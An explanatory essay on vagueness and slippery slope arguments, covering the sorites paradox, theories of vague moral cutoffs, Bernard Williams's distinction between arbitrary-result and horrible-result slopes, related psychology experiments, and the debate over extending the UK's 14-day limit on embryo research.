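# Vagueness and line-drawing in slippery slope arguments

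## The sorites paradox and conceptual slippery slopes

A slippery slope argument is an objection to a practice, A, on the ground that allowing A would lead to, or commit people to, allowing another practice, B, which is clearly objectionable. People use such arguments in disputes over abortion, euthanasia, gun control and free speech. Logicians often list them among the fallacies, but few philosophers now think that all of them fail. Whether one succeeds depends largely on what connects A with B.

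In *What's Wrong with Slippery Slope Arguments?* (1982), the philosopher Trudy Govier found that textbooks of the time gave three different accounts of what connects A to B in a slippery slope argument. On the conceptual account, the connection is vagueness. A shades into B by steps too small to matter, so there seems to be nowhere to stop. On the precedential account, it is the need to treat similar cases consistently, so that whoever allows A has set a precedent for B. On the causal account, it is a predicted series of events that A will set off and that will end in B. The same question can express any of the three. In *The Famous, or Infamous, Slippery Slope*, Govier reports that people in the abortion debate ask what separates an abortion at ten weeks from one at five months. They may mean that no line exists between the two, that the reasons for allowing one also cover the other, or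 that a society which allows the first will end up allowing the second. The last claim needs evidence about how societies behave, while the first seems to need only the sorites paradox, an old puzzle about heaps.

### The paradox

A vague term is a term with borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. "Heap", "bald" and "tall" are standard examples. Historians usually credit the puzzle about such terms to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and its name, the sorites paradox, comes from *soros*, the Greek for "heap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for it. There must be a finite series of cases, ordered along whatever dimension decides whether the term applies; neighbouring cases must differ only slightly; and the term must be true of the first case and false of the last. With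 grains of wheat, the argument goes as follows:

1. One grain does not make a heap.
2. For any number *n*, if *n* grains do not make a heap, then *n* + 1 grains do not.
3. Adding one grain at a time, 999,999 times, takes us from one grain to a million.
4. Therefore a million grains do not make a heap.

The second line is the tolerance premise, according to which a sufficiently small difference never changes whether the term applies. If *n* is 1, it follows that two grains do not make a heap, and if *n* is 2, that three do not. Each step uses *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", and it is hard to object to any of them.

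The argument also works in reverse. A million grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so the single grain left after 999,999 removals is a heap. Tolerance therefore implies both that no number of grains makes a heap and that any number does.

Giving up the tolerance premise is uncomfortable too. Write F(*n*) for "*n* grains do not make a heap". The premise is then ∀*n* (F(*n*) → F(*n* + 1)), and in classical logic its denial is ∃*n* (F(*n*) ∧ ¬F(*n* + 1)). This means that for some number *n*, *n* grains do not make a heap but *n* + 1 grains do, which hardly anyone believes on first hearing.

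### From "heap" to "acceptable"

A conceptual slope is the same argument with "acceptable" in place of the descriptive term. In an example from *Shifty morals* (Domosławski, 2025), Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in the park. He may presumably look away for five seconds but not for five minutes. But if one more second never makes a permissible lapse impermissible, then 295 one-second steps lead to the conclusion that he may look away for five minutes.

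Nobody who argues this way wants to conclude that B is acceptable. They argue that since B is unacceptable and every step from A to B is sound, A must be unacceptable too. In the usual example, A is an abortion soon after conception and B is one just before birth. Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, points out that this strategy rejects the first premise but keeps the tolerance premise, which can then be used to rule out other acts. If Darryl may not look away for five minutes, then by tolerance he may not look away for 299 seconds, and so on down to a blink. Applied generally, the strategy implies that nothing is permissible, which no user of slippery slope arguments wants to show.

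One can respond to the sorites paradox by rejecting the tolerance premise, denying that the chain of inferences is valid, or accepting the absurd conclusion. Asgeirsson argues that a slippery slope argument that really depends on a sorites series fails on all three responses. On most theories of vagueness, the conceptual slope has a valid form and the flaw is in the tolerance premise, although writers on applied ethics often call the argument "invalid".

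The underlying mistake is to infer that two kinds of act are alike because the boundary between them is blurred. Jefferson argues in *Slippery Slope Arguments* that the conceptual slope shows only that decisions about some middle cases will be somewhat arbitrary. There may still be a plain difference between the cases at the ends. Samuel Clarke made the same point in lectures of 1704–5, which Dougherty quotes in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*. Clarke observed that two colours can run into each other so gradually that a skilled eye cannot find where one stops, even though they are as different as black and white.

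Watson (2026), in *Vagueness*, suggests that the tolerance premise looks plausible because people confuse it with a weaker claim. Experience supports a generic claim, such as "speeds a tiny bit different from a fast one are still fast", and generic claims permit exceptions, as "dogs bark" does. The paradox needs a version with no exceptions, because one false step anywhere in the series breaks the argument. This seems right for Darryl. "One more second won't matter" is good advice about nearly every second, but it doesn't follow that all 295 together won't matter.

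### What the theories of vagueness imply for a moral cutoff

Most philosophers agree that the tolerance premise is less than true but disagree about why, and so about what sort of cutoff a moral term has.

Supervaluationists hold that our use of a vague term leaves open many admissible ways of making it precise, and that a sentence is true if it is true on all of them. On each way of making "heap" precise, some single grain makes the difference, so it is true that there is a cutoff, and the tolerance premise is false. But the cutoff's location varies, so it is not true of any particular number that it is the cutoff. Similarly, there would be a longest time for which Darryl may look away, but it would not be true of any particular time that it is the longest. Critics object that a true claim of the form "there is some *n*" ought to have a true instance. In ethics, supervaluationism implies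 that many candidate boundaries for "wrong" are on a par, and that none has what Dougherty calls a "special ethical glow". A rule-maker who picked one would be settling something that morality had left open.

Others hold that truth comes in degrees. Suppose that "Darryl may look away for this long" falls evenly from wholly true at five seconds to wholly false at five minutes. On the standard logic of this kind, which the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz devised, a conditional falls short of full truth only by the amount that truth drops from its first half to its second. Each of the 295 conditionals is then true to degree 294/295, or about 0.997. This explains why each conditional looks fine but the whole chain leads to a false conclusion. Acceptability declines gradually, with no cutoff, moral or otherwise. The numbers are the weak point because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy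 notes, a defender has to explain what a degree of truth is and what justifies any particular assignment. It is also far from clear that the view avoids sharp boundaries, for instance between "wholly true" and "very nearly true".

Epistemicists hold that every vague term has a sharp boundary and that we cannot know where it is. This is the most conservative view about logic and the least intuitive about language. On this view, one of the steps in the sorites is false. In ethics, this means that there is an exact longest time for which Darryl may look away. Dougherty shows how strange this can be with the case of an embryo developing in an incubator. On the epistemicist view, it may be permissible to end the life of one embryo and wrong to end the life of another that differs from it microscopically. Someone who believed this might come to care less about the mere fact that an act is permissible,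 if such a small difference can decide it.

Domosławski defends the epistemicist view that vague moral terms have exact cutoffs we cannot know. The meaning of a vague term depends on how people use it, and usage could easily have been slightly different. "Permissible" could then have picked out a property with a slightly different cutoff, so any belief about the exact cutoff could easily have been false and is therefore not knowledge. Miriam Schoenfield had objected that this view gets moral deliberation wrong, because asking how people use a word is no way to settle a moral question. Suppose it is borderline whether a woman who is 150 days pregnant may end the pregnancy. If usage fixes the boundary, she could apparently settle the matter by asking a linguist how her community uses the word "permissible".

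Domosławski replies that the linguist could not tell her. Meaning depends on many facts besides which sentences people assent to, and nobody knows the function that leads from those facts to a boundary. A whole community can also be wrong, even about clear cases, so on any theory of vagueness a survey of its opinions is a poor guide to what is permissible. This reply deals with the linguist, but only by making the boundary harder to discover. Dougherty reports that some philosophers think moral facts must be knowable if they are to guide action, and for them the reply makes the problem worse. Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, argues that the recent objections to epistemicism fail, so it is at least a live option.

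There is some evidence that people treat borderline moral cases differently from borderline cases of baldness. Sud, in *Vagueness, Normativity, and Inescapable Questions*, imagines Regina, who has promised to go to a party and meets a stranger in need on the way. She should keep her promise if the need is trivial and help if it is serious. In cases between these, she can sensibly keep wondering what she ought to do, even if she knows she will never find out. But once we agree that a man is borderline bald, it is odd to keep wondering whether he is *really* bald. Epistemicists might welcome this difference, since it looks as if there is a hidden answer about what Regina ought to do. Sud instead argues that people who have to act cannot avoid asking what they ought to do, whereas they can drop the question about baldness. On either explanation, an arbitrary ruling in the middle of a moral series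 leaves people with a doubt that an arbitrary ruling about baldness does not. That doubt may be part of why conceptual slopes persuade, but it gives no reason to question the verdicts at the two ends.

### When one principle covers both ends

Someone making a precedential argument claims that the principle that justifies A also justifies B. If it does, anyone who rejects B has to give up the principle. The argument is easy to mistake for a conceptual slope because both seem to imply that there is no difference between A and B, but a precedential argument doesn't need a series of small steps.

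In *Is there a logical slippery slope from voluntary to non-voluntary euthanasia?* (2011), David Albert Jones defends logical slippery slope arguments but dismisses the conceptual slope as a fallacy. He uses an example from the legal scholar John Keown, in which twin brothers have the same painful terminal illness. One is competent and asks a doctor for a lethal injection, and the doctor agrees that death would benefit him. The other cannot ask. Keown asks why the second brother should be denied the same benefit. As Jones restates the argument, a doctor who carries out voluntary euthanasia must judge that death is of overall benefit to the patient. Doctors already treat patients who cannot consent on the basis of overall benefit, so anyone who accepts euthanasia on request must also accept, in principle, some euthanasia without a request.

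Hallvard Lillehammer objected to Keown that a person may think both the request and the benefit necessary, and neither sufficient alone. Jones answers that Keown's critics assume this without adequate argument, and that acting for a patient's benefit cannot violate autonomy when the patient cannot choose. Jones's demand for a reason is fair, but the step from "benefit is part of the justification" to "benefit is enough when no request is possible" comes from ordinary medicine, and it applies to euthanasia only if euthanasia is like any other treatment. An advocate of voluntary euthanasia could say that killing, unlike setting a bone, always requires a request. The argument would still be valid, but the advocate would reject one of its premises.

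A more general objection predates Jones's paper. Govier argued in 1982 that if the first act is acceptable and the later ones are not, there must be a relevant difference between them. David Enoch repeated the point in 2001, arguing that a permissible act and an impermissible one are not like cases, so the duty to treat like cases alike cannot require someone who accepts the first to accept the second. Jones replies that the argument can leave open whether A is permissible and assume it only provisionally, as any *reductio ad absurdum* does with its premise.

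Jones is right about the logic, but the reply protects fewer arguments than it may seem to. Many people who warn of slippery slopes say that A is harmless in itself, and Govier's objection still applies to them because they have already conceded a difference between A and B. For someone undecided about A, the argument establishes only that A and B are either both acceptable or both unacceptable. Jefferson notes that it can then be used to defend B as well as to reject A. In the debate over cognitive enhancement, for instance, some writers argue that because better teaching and smaller classes are acceptable, methods that target the brain directly are acceptable too.

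People may overlook a real difference. In Govier's view, most slippery slope arguments assume this, usually without evidence, and it is a claim about human behaviour, which no analysis of "heap" or "acceptable" could establish. Enoch's *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments* (2001) describes slippery slope arguments as arguments from consequences that exploit our imperfect ability to make distinctions and act on them. Enoch argues that if we are bad at keeping to distinctions, we will also be bad at distinguishing good slippery slope arguments from bad ones, so there is a slippery slope argument against using slippery slope arguments at all.

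## Bernard Williams on arbitrary results and horrible results

Govier's three accounts differ over what connects A with B. The British moral philosopher Bernard Williams instead divided slippery slope arguments by what their users object to. His essay *Which slopes are slippery?* (Williams, 1995), first published in Michael Lockwood's 1985 collection on medical ethics, starts from the claim that if we allow some practice X, there will be a "natural progression" to an objectionable practice, Y. For Williams, the central question about such arguments is what a "natural progression" is.

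Williams distinguishes two kinds of slippery slope argument. A horrible-result argument is an objection to what lies at the bottom of the slope. An arbitrary-result argument is an objection to the slope itself, because any stopping place on it seems arbitrary.

Douglas Walton's 1992 classification of slippery slope arguments adds a mixed type to Govier's three, and Stancu (2026), in *Where do slippery slopes live*, reports that there is still no consensus on how many types there are. Williams's division cuts across Walton's and Govier's, because vagueness, precedent or a chain of events could each lead to a horrible result.

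### The two arguments in premises

Williams illustrates the horrible-result argument with embryo research. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) produces spare fertilised eggs, and researchers may experiment on them for a limited time. Opponents say that the permitted time will grow longer and longer, until researchers are experimenting on developed embryos. In premises:

1. If the law allows X, it will probably come to allow Y.
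2. Y is horrible.
3. So there is a reason not to allow X.

A critic can deny that Y will follow, deny that Y is horrible, or accept both premises and reply that X is worth the risk. Suppose X does *b* units of good, Y does *c* units of harm, and allowing X raises the probability of Y by *p*. The risk outweighs the benefit only if *pc* is greater than *b*. A small *p* may be enough if *c* is enormous. But long slopes tend to have a small *p*, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the bottom is about 35%.

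People seem to judge these arguments in roughly this way. In *The Slippery Slope Argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) asked 60 psychology students to rate four slippery slope arguments, on topics including euthanasia and stopping the post to houses with vicious dogs. The students found an argument more convincing when the slide was more likely and when the outcome was worse. If they were multiplying *p* by *c*, probability should also have mattered more for the worse outcomes. That interaction was not statistically significant, though the researchers say they found it in later work.

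The arbitrary-result argument has different premises:

1. X and Y lie at opposite ends of a series in which neighbouring cases hardly differ.
2. Anyone who allows X but not Y has to stop somewhere in the series.
3. Wherever they stop, they will treat two almost identical cases differently without a good reason.
4. It is wrong to do that.
5. So they should not allow X.

The arbitrary result argument doesn't require the end of the slope to be horrible. A hospital that gives free parking to relatives of long-stay patients has to decide how long a long stay is. It would be no disaster if everyone ended up parking free, but a family whose patient goes home a day too early to qualify will still feel cheated. Archard (2022), in *Genetic condition decision-making and slippery slopes*, reads Williams's argument similarly, as a worry that the slope has no determinate end and leads to a situation beyond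 moral control.

A critic can refute this argument by pointing to a difference within the series that matters, which makes the third premise false. Or the critic can deny the fourth premise, at least for cases where a line has to go somewhere and several places would do equally well. The critic can also point out that if X itself has no sharp boundary, a ban on X needs an arbitrary line too.

Evidence about the future does not answer the arbitrary-result argument. Suppose Parliament sets a time limit on embryo research and everyone is certain it will last for ever. That certainty fully answers the horrible-result argument, but someone making the arbitrary-result argument can still ask why the limit is not a day longer. An excellent reason for the limit would answer that question, but it would not show that the limit will last, because legislators often abandon rules that had excellent reasons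 behind them.

### Drawing a line and keeping to it

In a passage that Archard quotes, Williams notes that "indistinguishable from" is not a transitive relation. If A is indistinguishable from B, and B from C, it does not follow that A is indistinguishable from C. Suppose nobody can see a difference of less than a millimetre between two rods. If three rods measure 100, 100.6 and 101.2 millimetres, the first looks the same as the second and the second the same as the third, but the third is visibly longer than the first.

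This defeats the inference from "all the neighbours are alike" to "the two ends are alike". It doesn't defeat the tolerance premise, because that premise is about verdicts, and "gets the same verdict as" *is* transitive. Anyone who rejects the premise has to let two cases that nobody can tell apart fall on different sides of a line, which is the objection raised in the arbitrary-result argument.

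LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, cites Williams for the view that one can answer a conceptual slope by drawing a line. LaFollette adds that even if this reply is cogent, people and institutions may still slide across the line, because they tend to treat closely related cases alike even when they could in principle tell them apart. We can therefore ask both whether there is a good reason for a proposed line and whether people will keep to it. An age limit of eighteen for buying alcohol is hard to defend against a limit one month lower, but shops can apply it easily. "Serious disability" marks a distinction that plainly matters, but it is much harder to apply.

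Archard has first-hand experience of the second kind of case, having chaired the committee that decides which inherited conditions British clinics may test IVF embryos for. The law requires a significant risk of a "serious" physical or mental disability, and the committee judges seriousness by weighing many considerations. It takes each condition on its merits and is not bound by precedent. But long-serving members remember their earlier decisions, and when a new condition closely resembles one they have approved, they may feel that it warrants the same answer. Archard calls this a mixed slope, in which people who have allowed one case find it hard to refuse the next, largely because they cannot show a relevant difference. In such a committee, the lack of an obvious stopping place is part of the reason to expect a slide, so the complaint about arbitrariness lends some support to the prediction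 in a horrible-result argument.

### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

Williams describes another way that early decisions make later ones easier, using a comparison from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the 1930s and 1940s the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren sold his own pictures as Vermeers. They became increasingly incompetent, but experts kept accepting them. *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes Williams's account of Goodman's explanation, which is that the experts compared each new picture with a class of "Vermeers" that already included the earlier forgeries. It became obvious how awful the latest forgeries were only when people compared them with genuine Vermeers alone.

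Suppose experts accept a picture if it differs by at most *d* from one already accepted as a Vermeer. The first forgery can then differ from a real Vermeer by *d*, the second by 2*d*, and the *n*th by *nd*, so there is no limit to how bad an accepted forgery can be. If the experts compared every picture only with the real Vermeers, they would reject any picture that differed from all of those by more than *d*.

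In a sorites argument, by contrast, the standard does not change. Darryl can work through all 295 one-second steps in the park and still know at the end that five minutes is too long to look away, whereas the experts at the bottom of van Meegeren's slope no longer saw anything wrong. Williams argues that after a number of steps the original objections may seem misplaced, which is worse than having no adequate reason to refuse the next step.

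The comparison suggests that, as a precaution, a committee could test each new case against its first decisions, and the reasons for them, instead of its most recent ones. But who painted a picture is a fact that doesn't depend on what experts later think. Returning to an ethics committee's first decisions is an improvement only if they were right. Jefferson gives the gradual spread of smoking bans as an example of attitudes changing step by step, and observes that such changes are sometimes for the better.

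### Experiments on shifting categories

Psychologists have tested part of this mechanism. In *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) asked whether classifying one case changes how people classify similar ones and how convincing they find a slippery slope argument. The team first reported the central experiment in 2006, and Corner's doctoral thesis, *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (2008), describes it in detail.

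Sixty psychology students read that Finland protects land as an "Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty" if it has an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 114 and 149 species had not qualified, and areas with 224 and 259 had. The students had to decide whether an area with 179 species qualified. Some first learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and others that an area with 218 had. Since 179 is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218, the first group should have been more likely to say yes. Eleven of the 15 students in that group said yes, compared with none of the 15 in the other.

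The remaining 30 students rated an argument that the intermediate area should not be protected because the area with 179 species would then get protection too. Their average rating was 4.0 when the intermediate area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. They found the argument stronger in the same condition in which other students actually extended protection to the area with 179 species.

In a second experiment, 40 students made the decision twice. They first learned that the area with 218 species had qualified, and most refused to protect the one with 179. They then learned that an area with 194 species had also qualified, and this time half said yes. Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, take this as evidence that an intermediate case can make the same person revise a refusal. The students may also have assumed that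 the new fact should make a difference because they were then asked the same question again. Nobody switched from yes to no, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

Counting species has little to do with ethics, so Corner's thesis includes an experiment about crimes. On an imaginary island, each crime carried a sentence of either less than 20 years or at least 20 years. Fifty-two students rated the argument that if one kind of assault went into the lower category, assault with a gun would end up there too. The argument's average rating was 5.0 out of 10 when the first crime was assault with a knife and 2.7 when it was assault without a weapon. After the students learned that the first crime had gone into the lower category, their support for putting gun assault there averaged 5.2 in the knife group and 3.8 in the no-weapon group. The students had been told to ignore what would be morally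 right in real life.

This is good evidence that people stretch a category towards the cases they have recently included in it, but weaker evidence for a slide in moral judgement. The students had no view of their own about how many species make an area outstanding, so it was sensible for them to learn from each ruling where the Finnish government drew its line. The experts in van Meegeren's day, by contrast, had a standard and lost it. None of the experiments started with a moral distinction that participants already accepted and then eroded it. Psychologists have done little since to fill this gap. Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, count only a few lines of empirical research on what drives slippery slope thinking.

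### Why expect to lose a distinction that we can see?

Govert den Hartogh (*The slippery slope argument*, 1998) finds predictions of moral decline odd. As Jefferson presents the objection, the person warning of such a slope and the people the warning is supposed to convince can all see that A is acceptable and B is not, so it is unclear why they should expect to stop seeing it. Den Hartogh and LaFollette suspect that people who find the prediction plausible already think something is wrong with A. If so, the argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

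This objection doesn't apply to many slippery slope arguments, because they don't predict that anyone will stop seeing a distinction. Opponents of gun registration, for example, may expect people who already want confiscation to use the register to achieve it. People can also see a distinction and fail to act on it, which is why Enoch's definition mentions both seeing and acting. In LaFollette's example, an alcoholic who has been sober for two years asks a counsellor about having one drink at an office party. The counsellor rightly says no, although both of them know the difference between one drink and a relapse.

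The van Meegeren case is relevant to arguments that do predict a change in moral perception, because it shows that competent judges can lose a distinction without noticing. *Prevalence-induced concept change* (Levari et al., 2018) found that when unethical requests became rare, participants began to see innocuous requests as unethical. Similar shifts occurred even when the researchers warned people or paid them to resist, so warnings may not help. In the ethical case participants became stricter, whereas people who warn of slippery slopes usually fear laxity. The result therefore supports only the general claim that moral categories change with the cases people meet.

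Den Hartogh's suspicion still has some force. Jefferson points out that a slide is most likely when A and B seem very similar, and that in that case, if B is bad, A probably is too. A person who finds the slope convincing because of this similarity ought to say what is wrong with A. The exception is someone who expects other people to miss a real difference between A and B, an assumption that Govier found people usually make without evidence.

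### Could the people at the bottom be right?

In 2010, the philosopher Thomas Douglas raised a different difficulty, that better evidence for the slide also gives us more reason to doubt that it ends somewhere bad. If allowing A will lead our descendants to choose B, that is some evidence that they will sincerely believe B is right. Because they will have lived with A and heard more of the arguments about it, their belief is some evidence that B is right. If B's rightness is objective, that gives us some reason to help bring B about.

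LaFollette quotes an American preacher who argued in 1846 that slaves should not be freed, because a black man might then become governor and black men might sit as legislators and judges. The preacher's prediction was reasonable, but he was wrong to think the result terrible.

How much the point matters depends on whether people would come to accept B even if it were wrong. Suppose someone is 80% sure that genetic enhancement is wrong. They think that people used to gene therapy would accept enhancement with probability 0.9 if it is all right and 0.5 if it is wrong. If they become convinced that those people will accept it, they should lower their confidence that it is wrong to 0.4/0.58, or about 69%. If they think instead that familiarity with gene therapy would make acceptance equally likely whether or not enhancement is wrong, the prediction is no evidence either way and they should stay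 at 80%.

So the argument needs another premise, as Douglas recognises, which is that allowing A will corrupt people's judgement or stop them from acting on it. This is plausible for a first packet of cigarettes, because tobacco is addictive. Van Meegeren's experts are another example, because the "Vermeers" that gave them their extra experience also misled them. But if our descendants disagree with us, that doesn't prove their judgement has been corrupted, because they might simply have learned something.

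Douglas accepts that some endpoints are so clearly wrong that no prediction of future acceptance should change our minds, and gives involuntary euthanasia as a likely example. But if something is that clearly wrong, our descendants will probably see it too, which makes the slide less plausible. Williams's example has this problem. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes a version in which people grow used to research on early embryos, then on older embryos, and finally on foetuses and babies. Critics complain that it lacks empirical evidence. Research on babies would be horrible, but people used to embryo research would very probably still think so. An extension of the time limit by a week or two is far more likely, but the two sides disagree about whether that would be horrible.

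## When a sharp line on a continuum is justified

British law forbids researchers to keep a human embryo growing in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Critics will call that limit arbitrary if its defenders can't explain why it is not 13 or 15 days. "Arbitrary" can mean that there is no reason to have a line, no reason to put it in this part of the range, or no reason to put it at this exact point.

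The speed limit, an example from the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, shows that a line and its approximate position can be justified even when its exact position is arbitrary. Towns have good reason to set some limit, because faster cars kill more pedestrians and the police need a rule they can enforce. They also have good reason to set it near 30 miles per hour, since traffic would hardly move at 5 and many more people would die at 70. But nobody can say why it should be 30 and not 31, except that 30 is easier to remember.

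The exact position of the line also matters much less than its general region. If harm varies smoothly with the speed limit, then near the best limit the extra harm usually grows roughly with the square of the error. On that approximation, a limit that is 10 miles per hour off does 100 times as much extra harm as one that is 1 mile per hour off, so a council could sensibly spend months deciding between 20 and 30 but no time deciding between 30 and 31.

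### Every rule separates some neighbours

If a rule gives an answer for every case in a finite series, and the answers at the two ends differ, then the rule must give different answers for some pair of neighbouring cases. Otherwise each case would get the same answer as the next, and the first would get the same answer as the last. Adding categories doesn't remove the sharp boundary. If a rule-maker puts "ask a committee" between "allowed" and "forbidden", the rule has two sharp boundaries instead of one.

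Any rule that allows one end of a continuum and forbids the other will treat some nearly identical cases differently. The only rules that avoid this allow everything or forbid everything, and treating the two ends alike is usually a worse mistake. The complaint that a line separates similar cases is therefore no reason by itself to prefer a cutoff of 31 to one of 30. A critic of a particular line has to show that another line would be better placed or easier to apply.

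*Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making* (Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov, 2015) generalizes this result to include quantities, such as speed, that have no "next" value. In the paper's example, Max sorts the numbers from 0 to 1 into "close to 1" and "not close to 1". He is consistent and never calls a number close while calling a larger one not close, so there must be a boundary, *v*. Eubulides then asks Alex, a rational observer, whether a small enough increase ever turns a number that is not close to 1 into one that is. If *v* itself counts as close, Alex can safely say no, because any number below *v* can be increased slightly and still be below *v*. But the steps have to shrink as the numbers approach *v*. If *v* is 0.75, Alex can go from 0.5 to 0.625 and then to 0.6875, halving the remaining distance each time, without ever reaching *v*. Slippery slope arguments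 use steps of a fixed size, such as a day, and enough of those will always cross the line.

Max, Alex and a friend, Zora, then have to agree on a boundary for everyone to use. They can choose 3/4 without knowing of any principle that rules out 3001/4000. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov hold that such a choice is unjustifiable, unavoidable and rational. They compare it to deciding which of three different postcards to send to each of three people, with no instructions about who gets which. In their view, the sorites persuades partly because people correctly see that they can't justify any exact boundary and then wrongly conclude that they can't set one.

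This is a good diagnosis, although the example is simpler than most lawmaking. Max's rules give no reason to prefer one part of the range to another, whereas a council can set a speed limit far too high or too low. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov also say that an arbitrary choice can be neither right nor wrong, which an epistemicist would deny. The dispute hardly matters to a rule-maker, because a correct cutoff that nobody can discover doesn't help them choose between 30 and 31.

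### Why lines hold or slip

A well-placed line may still move. The economists Rizzo and Whitman, in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003), describe a process they call "sorites with precedent". Suppose cases fall on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the clearest case for taking some action and 0 the clearest case against. If judges treat cases less than 0.1 apart as similar, they can take the action at 0.95, follow that precedent at 0.9, then at 0.85, and after 17 such steps take it at 0.1, where it is plainly wrong. If the early cases came from the other end, the same habit would lead the judges to refuse the action where it is plainly right. The experts who accepted van Meegeren's later forgeries made much the same mistake.

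Rizzo and Whitman expect more slipping where the key terms are vague, where decision-makers hold conflicting theories, or where a standard is precisely defined but hard to apply. For example, economists can define "efficient" quite exactly, but a court that cannot measure efficiency will rely on what earlier courts called efficient, and the slide can begin there.

One remedy is a bright line, a rule that depends on an easily checked fact. Rizzo and Whitman's example is a rule that a state may execute murderers only if their IQ is 71 or higher. IQ is a proxy here, a measurable substitute for something that matters but is hard to measure. Judges can check the score without comparing the prisoner with the last one. But the line itself can still move gradually, because someone will ask why a score of 70 should make all the difference, and legislators can then lower the number a point at a time.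 Rizzo and Whitman add that a rule's arbitrariness may weaken the rule-maker's resolve to keep it. However, amending a statute is usually harder than stretching a precedent, and a constitution can make it even harder by requiring a supermajority.

The legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg argued in 1991 that slippery slope arguments are strongest when applied to institutional norms such as law, and have only marginal importance in morality. Precedent is one plausible explanation. A court's decision constrains later courts, while someone thinking about ethics can drop an earlier judgement that was mistaken. But the difference is one of degree, because the members of Archard's committee felt pressure to follow their earlier decisions even though no rule of precedent bound them.

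Some stopping places are also easier to keep to than others. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who have to coordinate without talking tend to choose whatever stands out. For example, many people pick Grand Central Station when asked where they would meet a stranger in New York. The blogger Scott Alexander applied this to slippery slopes in 2012 and called the resulting stopping points "Schelling fences". He imagines Gandhi being offered money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to kill. One pill may look like a good bargain, but taking it would make Gandhi less reluctant to take the next. He needs to settle on a stopping point in advance, and he is more likely to keep to one that stands out.

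One reason to set a speed limit at exactly 30 rather than 31 is that 30 stands out to the people who have to keep the rule, and it stands out even more once it is the law. This doesn't imply any moral difference between driving at 30 and driving at 31.

### Why 14 days?

An American advisory board proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research in 1979. A British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984, and Parliament enacted it in 1990. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* (Chan, 2018) sets out the committee's reasons. One was concern about pain. The nervous system begins to develop at about day 17, and the committee subtracted "a few days" to be safe. Another was individuation, the point at which there is definitely one individual. The primitive streak, a band of cells that marks the start of the body's layout, forms at about day 15, and after that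 the embryo can no longer split into twins.

Both reasons justify drawing the line within a range of days, but not on a particular day. If the committee had subtracted two or four days from 17 instead of three, the limit would have been 15 or 13 days. The primitive streak is less exact than it looks, because it forms gradually and appears at different times in different embryos. The Act therefore uses both tests. According to the regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), research must stop at 14 days or when the streak appears, whichever comes first.

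*Legal protections for in vitro embryos in Paraguay and comparative contexts* (Lezcano, González Morel and colleagues, 2025) says the Warnock report recognised that the 14-day limit was an arbitrary compromise, meant to calm the public and give scientists enough time to work. Chan argues that the exact day mattered less to the success of British regulation than having some limit that was politically legitimate and backed by criminal penalties.

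Even if the primitive streak appeared at a single instant, it might not mark the beginning of an individual. An embryo's ability to become two doesn't show that it isn't one individual now. A flatworm can be cut into two living flatworms, but before the cut there is one flatworm. And if individuality does begin with the streak, it doesn't follow that the new individual has the moral status of a person. Chan points out that the Warnock committee did not claim that it has this status. The committee's arguments offered some assurance that no single identifiable being existed before day 14, and left open what exists afterwards. The streak is a good place for a line if one already believes that individuality matters morally, but otherwise it is mainly a convenient one.

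### The pressure for 28 days

For decades the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because nobody could keep an embryo alive for that long. In 2016 two teams came close, and both ended their experiments at 13 or 14 days, citing the rule. Calls to extend it followed. In November 2024 the HFEA recommended raising the limit to 28 days. Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments* (2025) records a health minister's reply in July 2025 that the government had "no current plans" to change the law. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, recommended 30 days. Only Parliament can change the limit, which is still 14 days.

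In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, notes that scientists accepted the 14-day limit on embryo research when it barely restricted them and began to call for an extension once they could hope to pass it. Smajdor suggests that the limit may never have been a moral constraint at all. That history is consistent with a slippery slope, but also with reasonable people having had little cause to weigh the benefits of research on day 20 while such research was impossible. The limit has also held for a decade under real pressure. According to a June 2026 briefing from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, researchers are destroying embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, and no longer because of technical limits.

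The reasons people give for an extension are better evidence than its timing. In sorites with precedent, the only reason for each step is that it is close to the last. Nobody is arguing for 28 days because 15 is close to 14. The proposals would double the limit in one openly debated step, and their supporters offer reasons that can be checked one by one.

The argument about pain is the best of these. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018) report in *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?* that an embryo has no functional neural connections or sensory systems at 28 days, so it cannot suffer. If they are right, the Warnock committee's margin of safety was larger than it needed to be. The argument also supports extending the limit only until those connections form.

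Their answer on individuation is weaker. They argue that research embryos will be destroyed anyway and so have no potential for personhood to lose, which makes it unclear why a two-week delay would make anything worse. But the same argument applies to a two-month delay. The Bishop of Chelmsford took the opposite view in a House of Lords debate in June 2026. Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Chelmsford speaks in debate on fertility treatments* (2026) quotes the bishop as accepting that research between days 14 and 28 might bring medical benefits, but holding that individuation and identity matter to moral status. Better culture techniques give someone with that view no reason to move the line.

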